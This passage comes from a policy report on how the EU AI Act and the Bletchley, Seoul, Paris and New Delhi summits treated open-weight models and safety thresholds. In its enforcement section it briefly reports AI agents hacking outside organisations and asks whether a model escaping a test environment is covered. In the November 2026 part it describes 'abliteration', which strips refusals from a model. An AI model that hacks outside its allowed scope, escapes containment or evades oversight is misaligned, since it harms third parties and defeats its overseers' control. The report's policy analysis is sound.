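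Mistral has more at stake. Compliance Kit, a compliance vendor, lists Mistral's Large 2 among about 25 systemic-risk models worldwide as of April 2026 in its glossary, *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*. Mistral had fought binding rules on models but still signed the Code, and if the glossary is right, it is now subject to the strictest of those rules.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act still binds these companies when they put models on the EU market, but the Commission has to assess their compliance without the Code as a common standard.

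### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or change the articles on the open-source exemption and the compute threshold.

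The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra safety questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The first real test of the Office's powers concerns closed models. The Commission began examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

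A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Such an order cannot reach weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission would have to act before an open model is published. To do that, it depends heavily on developers to report their training computation and risks honestly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

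### What the three governments changed

France, Germany and Italy helped weaken the Act's duties on models. Parliament had wanted substantial duties for all foundation models, but the final Act reserves most of them for models above a threshold that, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 met at the time. Nobody in this dispute proposed a ban on publishing weights.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more ally to block the Act. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have almost half. This is much stronger evidence of bargaining power than anything in the record of the G7 code. Together, the three governments were probably pivotal in making the lower tier so light, although American lobbying may have helped to win over others.

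Their influence had limits. They failed to replace the law with codes of conduct, exclude sanctions at the start or prevent a second tier. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported in November that a graduated compromise seemed to be getting less likely, but negotiators agreed on one within weeks. The second tier has also come to cover more models without any amendment, because more of them cross the threshold as training runs get larger.

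Supporters of the exemption can fairly reply that it is proportionate and does not weaken the rules on dangerous models. A university that publishes a small model should not need to keep a file for regulators who can download the model and test it themselves. The exemption removes no safety duties, since developers of closed models of the same size have none either. Özcan and colleagues warned against a system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get little. The Act avoids this above the threshold. Below it, the authorities lose the right to see the developer's own test results, which an open-source developer need not publish. That loss matters, but it is small if the threshold is in the right place.

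The level of the threshold therefore matters more than the exemption. Two of the three governments, France and Germany, have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it, because 10²⁵ operations no longer distinguishes the most advanced models. The Commission can change the figure without reopening the Act and lists the threshold as under review, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change. If the figure rose to 10²⁶, the very large open-source model in the table would qualify for the exemption and lose all its safety duties, unless the Commission designated it individually.

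## The Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The G7 leaders had adopted their code two days earlier, and France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper on the AI Act about two weeks later. China took part, and the organisers explicitly put open models on the agenda. Delegates disagreed about them, and the governments' declaration does not mention them. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies, six of them from middle powers, promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. That promise very probably covers publishing weights. There is no good evidence that a middle power blocked anything stronger at either summit.

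### What the governments wrote at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) names 28 countries and the EU. They were worried about misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing, and encouraged these developers to disclose how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Each country remained free to choose its own rules. The declaration has no provisions on releasing models or securing their weights, and it sets no risk threshold, so an open-weight developer could do everything it asks and still publish its model's weights.

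The UK Government's record of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), contains stronger ideas. It lists eight subjects that participants wanted to take up again at later summits. One was a suggestion that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, perhaps once it reaches a certain capability. Such a model would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. Another was a debate about open-source models, which might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. The summary does not attribute either entry to a government or company. If the gates applied to published weights, they would be a strict rule on release, because the developer would have to prove the model safe even after users removed its safeguards.

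The chairs of the first day's round tables recorded more of the argument in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group discussing unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, saw some benefits in open access, such as transparency and research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has been released openly. The round table on national policy had licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but its published summary mentions neither. The scientists asked for a discussion of open and closed release that was not too heated, and thought that the size of a model mattered. The summaries of the second day's round tables, published under the same title (UK Government, 2023), do not mention open models.

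Ministers from middle powers chaired some of these sessions and let alarming conclusions go on the record. Canada's François-Philippe Champagne chaired the session on misuse, where participants called for decisive global action. Singapore's Josephine Teo chaired the session on loss of control, where participants considered greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed on a plan for testing with leading companies, including Mistral and Meta. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after deployment. The plan required testing but set no consequence for a model that did badly. The governments also planned to share results with the countries where a model "will be deployed", which for a model with downloadable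 weights could mean every country.

### What people argued that week

According to a Politico newsletter of 3 November, reproduced by OpenUK (2023), OpenAI and Anthropic were inclined towards closed models, while Meta, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI favoured open ones. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, who pressed a more optimistic view of the technology, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told Politico that the case for open source was a bit like saying anyone could have a gun, but she thought a ban would give all the power to big companies. She had heard no real consensus at the round tables she attended.

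Supporters of openness also circulated a letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually drew 1,821 signatures. They argued that outside scrutiny makes technology safer and that hurried regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. The signatories included two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, as well as Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Cédric O. By signing, Barrot publicly supported openness, but he did not necessarily oppose any particular rule, since the signatories acknowledged that open models carry risks and that they disagreed about how to manage their release. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese academics at the summit, by contrast, had joined a call for stricter measures.

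China's government took a different position from those academics. Its vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, called at the summit for making AI available to the public "under open-source terms", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. But Yi Zeng asked at the summit whether the open-source tradition could continue for large models when anyone might misuse them. The press reported no call for open release as explicit as Wu's from any middle-power delegation in the sessions.

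The one first-hand account of governments disagreeing about open source behind closed doors comes from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the American company Inflection AI. He told reporters that the formal discussions had exposed significant disagreements between countries more and less in favour of it (PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*). He named no country in that remark and described no dispute over wording. Jess Whittlestone, a delegate from the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave a milder account in TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). She said people in her discussions largely agreed on the need to get beyond a choice between open and closed, but not on what should replace it. She thought the summit had too many other subjects to settle the matter.

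TIME reports that the British government announced the declaration at the start of the summit, so arguments in later sessions could not have removed anything from it. Any bargaining over the text took place earlier, and neither Suleyman nor Whittlestone describes it.

Outside analysts connect France with resistance more often than any other middle power. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) observed that France had signed the summit declarations while playing down the grave risks they describe. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* calls open-source AI a core element of France's national strategy. It is therefore plausible that France would have objected to a limit on publishing weights, but Carnegie was criticising French scepticism about frontier risks in general, and France did sign the declarations.

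### The Seoul Declaration

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement and a set of company commitments, with a different list of signatories for each.

The leaders' text had the fewest government signatories. They were the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, supported the G7 code, and took note of the companies' commitments. In an annex, they agreed to bring their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, into an international network.

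The declaration refers to "publicly available" AI systems only in a passage about environmental sustainability. The phrase could include open-weight models. The annex uses it for the systems that safety institutes study. The annex also promises cooperation based on "openness", meaning openness between governments. Neither text limits what a developer may publish.

### What the companies promised

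The companies' promises were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text, in which each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The central commitments work as follows:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers how well its safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse.
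2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models are.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

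Further commitments cover internal responsibility, public reporting and the involvement of outsiders.

The text does not define "deploy", so a company could argue that it only publishes the weights and that the people who download and run them do the deploying. This argument is weak because Meta and Mistral both signed and both publish weights, so the promise would do little to restrain them if publication did not count. In the UK Government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also described the commitments as setting risk thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". Her description does not have the authority of a court ruling, but she represented one of the two governments that had announced the commitments.

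Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and its new model can give such help when its refusals are switched off. The company may still be able to offer the model through its own servers, with filters and customer checks. Before publishing the weights, it would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after hostile fine-tuning, perhaps because the relevant material was removed from the training data. If it cannot show this, it has to keep the weights private. Withholding the weights counts as a mitigation, so the company need not abandon the model.

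The Seoul commitments go further than the G7 code because developers have to state their limits in advance. As under the code, though, each company judges its own models. Governments contribute to these thresholds only "as appropriate", and nobody can penalise a company that breaks its commitments.

The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap because it limits the commitments to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a developer could say that the commitments do not apply to its open-weight model. That model could still have dangerous abilities that first appeared in a closed model and are just as dangerous in a downloadable one. Read this way, the commitments would cover the leading closed developers but not most of the companies that publish weights.

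The companies also promised to protect weights from theft. They would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased" weights, a phrase from the 2023 American commitments, and explain in their frameworks how they would secure unreleased weights. Like similar provisions in the G7 code, these promises concern security, so any limit on publishing weights has to come from the promise on deployment.

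### The middle-power companies

Of the sixteen original signatories, nine were from the United States, one (Zhipu) was from China, and six were from middle powers, according to the list of home countries in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British government added more names on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. They brought the total to twenty, but none came from a middle power.

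Many signatories did not produce the framework they had promised. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024). The table shows METR's findings for the six middle-power companies.

| Company | Home | Published policy | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Security for weights |
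|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | France | No | – | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | No | – | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No | – | – | – |

METR compares the policies on nine elements. Open release is not one of them, but they still give some idea of how each policy would bear on a decision to publish weights.

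G42's policy comes closest to the Seoul text. One of its thresholds is the ability to enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and it sets conditions for halting both development and deployment. If G42 counts publishing weights as deployment, it would have to withhold the weights of a model that crossed this threshold unless the model's safeguards still worked after download. Naver's policy covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. It has conditions for halting deployment, but METR did not count it among the policies with capability thresholds, so it is harder for outsiders to tell when Naver would halt deployment.

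Cohere's policy would do the least to prevent an open release. METR found that it sets no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real problems for a company that sells to businesses, but the Seoul commitments were about severe risks and called for thresholds.

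Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, the two of the six best known for publishing weights, are among the companies without a published policy. Mistral has since accepted a similar obligation in Europe by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes as requiring developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. But Mistral has not publicly stated the level of risk at which it would withhold a model's weights.

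American companies did better, with nine of eleven signatories publishing a policy. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy by METR's count, although Zhipu, now called Z.AI, helped write the 2026 framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues. Three out of six is a poor record for the middle powers, but the numbers are small, and most of these companies were further from the frontier than the American ones. They may have seen little reason to write a policy for models they did not have. A company's failure to publish a policy also doesn't show that its government opposed the commitment.

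### The promise of shared thresholds

On the second day in Seoul, ministers took up the question of who should set the thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready before the summit in France. In their statement, they named two kinds of capability as possible sources of severe risk: helping non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

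A shared threshold could have stopped each company from choosing its own limit and could also have restricted open release. The ministers referred to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and their criteria for assessing risk included a model's reach, its foreseeable misuse, and how well its safeguards withstand attack and manipulation. On these criteria, an open-weight model would usually be judged riskier than the same model available only through a company's servers.

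The statement is still far from such a rule, though. The ministers "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals". They would identify the point at which risk becomes severe, but did not say that a government would prevent the release of a model beyond it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted the statement's lack of specificity. A government that wanted no limits on open weights could have signed it without giving up much.

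Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, including the United States and most of the middle powers with an interest in open models, among them France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. China took part in the discussions but did not sign (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, though the EU's signature covered Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. Brazil's absence could reflect an objection, but it could just as easily mean that no minister was available.

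France and many other countries agreed to look for thresholds that might one day restrict what their own companies could publish, which fits poorly with the theory that middle powers kept limits from being considered. China was the major supplier of open models that did not join. Its reasons are not public, and it may have objected to another part of the statement or to how the hosts drafted it.

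### The co-hosts and the missing rule

The British government had more control over the texts than other middle powers did because it chaired Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul. Its ministers were openly reluctant to restrict open models. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Politico during the Bletchley summit that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". He pointed to start-ups that had built billion-dollar businesses on open source within months. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, later committed to a very high bar too, according to Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*.

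A chair with these views could have kept a limit on open weights out of the Bletchley draft without anyone having to object. But the views still allowed restrictions that met a high bar, and a threshold for severe risks might meet it. Britain also published the suggestion about gates and promoted the thresholds in Seoul. Its ministers seem to have wanted rules that depended on how dangerous a model was, whether or not its weights were public.

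South Korea's priorities were broader. Its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said that the summit had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and he wanted to promote low-power AI chips. In Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* he welcomed the company commitments and said that no country or company could make AI safe alone. The ministerial statement reflects these broader priorities in long passages on access to AI resources for start-ups, researchers and developing countries. None of these remarks concerns open weights. Korea helped to expand the agenda beyond safety, but the ministers still promised thresholds, and the companies still agreed not to deploy models that exceeded their own.

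The suggestion about gates is the best candidate for a release provision that one party proposed and another weakened. A participant at Bletchley wanted governments to presume some models dangerous until proven safe. Under the Seoul commitments, companies judged the danger themselves against their own thresholds, and the result had no legal force. This would be a clear case of weakening if the Seoul text had started as a version of the Bletchley suggestion.

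The Seoul commitments more likely grew out of companies' own frontier safety policies, which they closely resemble, and were probably an attempt to spread those policies to more companies. According to METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, companies had begun to publish them that September. Donelan chaired a round table on them at Bletchley, covering thresholds and commitments to mitigate risks in advance. There is no record of a government proposing the stricter version as text for either summit, and so no record of another government rejecting it.

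It is also doubtful that an objection from a middle power such as France or Britain would have changed the result at Bletchley. A declaration limiting open release would have needed China's agreement, and Wu was there asking for more open-source AI. The British government presented China's attendance as an achievement, so it had strong reason to avoid a clause that China might refuse to sign.

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, so it cannot be the reason the text sets no limit on releasing models. Apart from the United States, every government behind the text was a middle power or the EU, so a French or British objection could have mattered more there. Showing that it did would require a participant's account that a draft included such a limit, or that the hosts left it out because they expected a refusal.

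## The Paris and New Delhi summit declarations

A host can shape a summit by setting its agenda, without vetoing anything. It chooses the themes, invites the participants and usually writes the first draft, and a subject it leaves out tends to stay out unless another government cares enough to put it back. France and India, which both openly favour open AI, hosted the two summits after Seoul, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Neither declaration limits the release of models or mentions the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. France began turning its summit away from safety before Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration cannot have caused the whole change. There is much less evidence that either host turned its summit away from safety to protect open weights.

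### The Paris statement

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift from AI safety to adoption, beginning with the summit's name. The French government also wanted a much bigger event than Bletchley, which Britain had limited to 100 people. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

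The Paris summit's declaration is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025). This report cites the copy that EU governments received three days before the meeting. One of the three principles behind the signatories' plans was "solutions", meaning a focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The signatories also wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and hoped to avoid market concentration.

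The signatories clearly endorsed open models, but the declaration's wording about countries' frameworks left each government free to restrict them at home. The declaration also did not distinguish between a small translation model and a frontier model. Özcan and colleagues criticised this because the case for publishing the small model is much easier to make.

The declaration covered safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

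The main new project was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Its founders would support freely available digital tools and help with data, model development, audits, computing power and funding. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also cites a Politico report on plans for an AI Foundation funded by governments, companies and philanthropies. The foundation's first projects would include linguistic diversity and tools for trust and safety. A summit host can use projects like these to promote open AI through funding, without having to persuade other countries to agree on rules.

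### The drafts

Transformer published a 30 January draft of the statement. Over the following week, the drafters added a footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses of AI and replaced a sentence about discussions in other international forums with one about mapping existing AI governance. The passages on open models and safety stayed the same, so the drafters did not remove a limit on release in that last week.

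The Paris statement changed during drafting, so earlier versions might support different conclusions. The European Commission negotiated for the EU and showed member states drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The final version took account of the member states' written comments. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the drafters had again scaled back their plans on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. They had also given the United Nations a larger place and the OECD a smaller one.

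The draft of 14 January is the most interesting of the three, because the Biden administration was still in office. It is not public.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the Paris summit. Transformer pointed out that the leaked draft of the Paris statement contained no thresholds and no plan for developing any, and the final statement did not add them.

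One explanation is that France dropped the subject. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. An organiser with that opinion had little reason to set aside time to decide when such risks become intolerable. The French government did not respond when Transformer asked for comment.

The other explanation is that nobody pursued the thresholds. Many governments, including France, had made the promise, and there is no public sign that any of them wrote a proposal. The summit's five themes, which included "trust in AI", did not rule one out. EU governments had three chances to ask for thresholds, and whatever they asked for, they all voted to endorse a statement without any. Britain had promoted the idea in Seoul but did not mention thresholds when it publicly explained why it had not signed in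 Paris.

These explanations are compatible and probably both true. The proposals made little progress, and France, as host, did not want to ask for them. It let the promise lapse, which is a passive form of agenda-setting. Calling this blocking would require evidence that someone made a proposal and France refused it.

The companies did somewhat better at keeping their Seoul commitments. CSIS found that many had met them by the time of the summit, but none presented its safety framework there. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead.

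### Why the United States and Britain refused

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the Paris statement, and Özcan and colleagues later counted slightly more. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

According to CSIS, the United States objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that hasty regulation could kill the technology. The British government gave almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security".

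Some observers doubted that Britain's reasons were so different from those of the United States. The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025) describes reports that Britain would refuse to sign after the United States had raised concerns about the wording. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States didn't sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. Britain may have wanted a tougher text, to stay close to a new American president, or both.

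Neither government is reported to have objected to the passage on open models. If Britain's explanation was sincere, Britain, a middle power, refused to sign because the text did too little about security, the opposite of what the theory of middle-power resistance predicts.

The American refusal to sign also suggests that the drafters did not leave out thresholds just to win American support. They kept the language on inclusion, gender equality, sustainability and the UN, all of which the new administration was likely to dislike, and went ahead without its signature.

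### Why India favours open models

India had more practical reasons than France to want open models. France has Mistral, which competes by publishing weights, while India is mainly a very large user of other countries' models. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems that would increase trust and transparency. One of the seven themes of India's own summit a year later was "democratizing AI resources", which its declaration connected with affordable access, so that every country could develop and deploy AI for its own citizens.

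Open weights suit that aim because Indian developers can adapt them to regional languages without waiting for a foreign company to do it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026), published nine days before the New Delhi summit began, addresses a similar argument to Europe, Britain and Japan. The institute argues that a national frontier model would fall behind the leaders within months, so governments should focus on adapting and deploying open models. It also warns against depending on a single family of American or Chinese models.

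India also wanted to change the summits' focus. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India widened it from frontier risks and safeguards to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. This is a reasonable priority for a government that sees slow adoption as the bigger danger, whatever its view on publishing weights.

### The New Delhi declaration

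The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, mentions open-source AI once. The participants agreed that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" could help AI systems spread and adapt across sectors.

The New Delhi sentence is weaker than the Paris wording. It is about applications, while the Paris statement was about models, so a country could endorse it and still oppose publishing frontier weights. "Other accessible approaches" could include a cheap subscription to a closed model, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide when openness is a good idea. India probably had the strongest interest of any host in cheap, adaptable models, yet it obtained weaker wording on openness than France had.

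The passage on security is equally mild. The participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which contains no mention of "safety", "risk", thresholds, Bletchley or Seoul.

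The drafts show little about how this came about. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' meeting. Its sentences on open source and security are the same as those in the final text, so any bargaining over them happened before the revised draft. The previous version is not public.

The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The number of endorsers kept growing, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts it at 91 countries and organisations.

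The differences between the two declarations suggest why Washington signed the New Delhi one. Most of what it had disliked in Paris was gone, apart from a concern with energy and natural resources. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity", "gender" or "sustainable", and it does not mention any UN process on AI governance. It refers to national sovereignty and to voluntary measures led by industry. Indian officials may have written it this way to win American support, or American officials may have asked for it, and no participant's account establishes which.

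Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises that companies made at the summit. The companies agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and local settings. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal that a model's safeguards fail in those languages. But the companies did not repeat the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks they could not control.

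India's public claims of success were mostly about money and the breadth of support. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, called the summit a "grand success" and said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments. There is no public account of an Indian negotiator claiming to have kept a limit on open models out of the text. India might have chosen not to publicize such a win, especially since the United States and China both signed, but it is more likely that there was no dispute over a limit.

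### Did the hosts or Washington change the subject?

The evidence that the hosts moved the summits away from safety is strongest for Paris, mainly because of the timing. Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 already referred to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen a name without "safety" in it while Joe Biden was president, nearly six months before Trump's election. CSIS describes Vance as agreeing with shifts that Macron had already proposed. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise presents the summit as a platform for Macron's "third way" between the United States and China.

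The name "AI Action Summit" is limited evidence, because the Seoul ministers used it in the same sentence that promised thresholds. France had accepted a summit about action that would also consider when a model was too dangerous. Something changed between the Seoul meeting and the Paris summit, a period that included the American election.

Others give more weight to competition between the great powers. EPC's *The Paris Summit*, from a Brussels think tank, attributes the move away from safety to the AI race between the United States and China. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, concluded that the summits' focus had shifted from global risks to national competition. Even Britain, which had started the series as a safety summit, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris meeting. This suggests that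 a different host might not have kept the word "safety" in the declaration either.

This explanation fits New Delhi better than Paris. By 2026 the American position was well known, and a host that wanted the American signature had good reason to avoid thresholds. India got the signature, but the text does not show whether it gave up anything it wanted in return, because a declaration about development and voluntary measures suited both governments.

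The size of the meetings probably mattered too. Jessica Galissaire, an expert whom Kroet interviewed for Euronews, said that when so many countries draft a text together, the result is often "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". This can happen even if no country opposes thresholds. But France chose to invite more than 100 countries, so this explanation also depends partly on the host's choices.

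On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together heads of government, AI companies and researchers, about 50 participants in all, for talks on AI safety in Paris and online. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

In the resulting text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledged the risk from removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests. They agreed that it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The companies that signed included Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading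 open models, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The declaration still has no limit on publishing weights. Developers promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any copy that someone has already downloaded. The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those standards could restrict open release, but the text doesn't require any authority to adopt one that does. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

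The table compares the four texts. For the last one, it shows only the governments that signed on the day.

| Text | Shared limits on dangerous models | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Plan to develop thresholds | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
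| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, November 2026 | Plan for a common framework on evaluation and risk management | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The November declaration did mention the removal of safeguards this time, although Macron was still president and Mistral was still publishing weights. This suggests that a host with a stake in open weights will not always keep their dangers off the agenda. The declaration also shows that middle powers can write a safety text without the United States or China, although only nine governments signed it on the day, compared with more than 60 signatories in 2025.

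The comparison is imperfect because much else had changed by then. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have followed other governments. Either way, its support for open models was compatible with a text about their dangers, so that support is a weaker explanation for the silence of February 2025.

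French planning papers from before the American election in November 2024 would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings. If those papers did not include thresholds, the later change in American policy did not remove them. If thresholds were included and then disappeared over the winter, the American explanation would become much stronger, particularly if French officials wrote that they wanted the new administration's support. The draft of 14 January 2025 would help less because it was written after the election result was known. For New Delhi, the version before the revision of 10 February would show whether India first asked for more on open models or on safety, and delegations' comments on it would show who objected.

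Even if such papers proved that France had dropped the thresholds, they might not show that it did so for the sake of open weights. Macron wanted investment and Bouverot did not believe in catastrophic risk, and either would have been a sufficient reason to drop them.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, which are using AI for the prosperity and progress of all and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It has left room in the programme for new developments.

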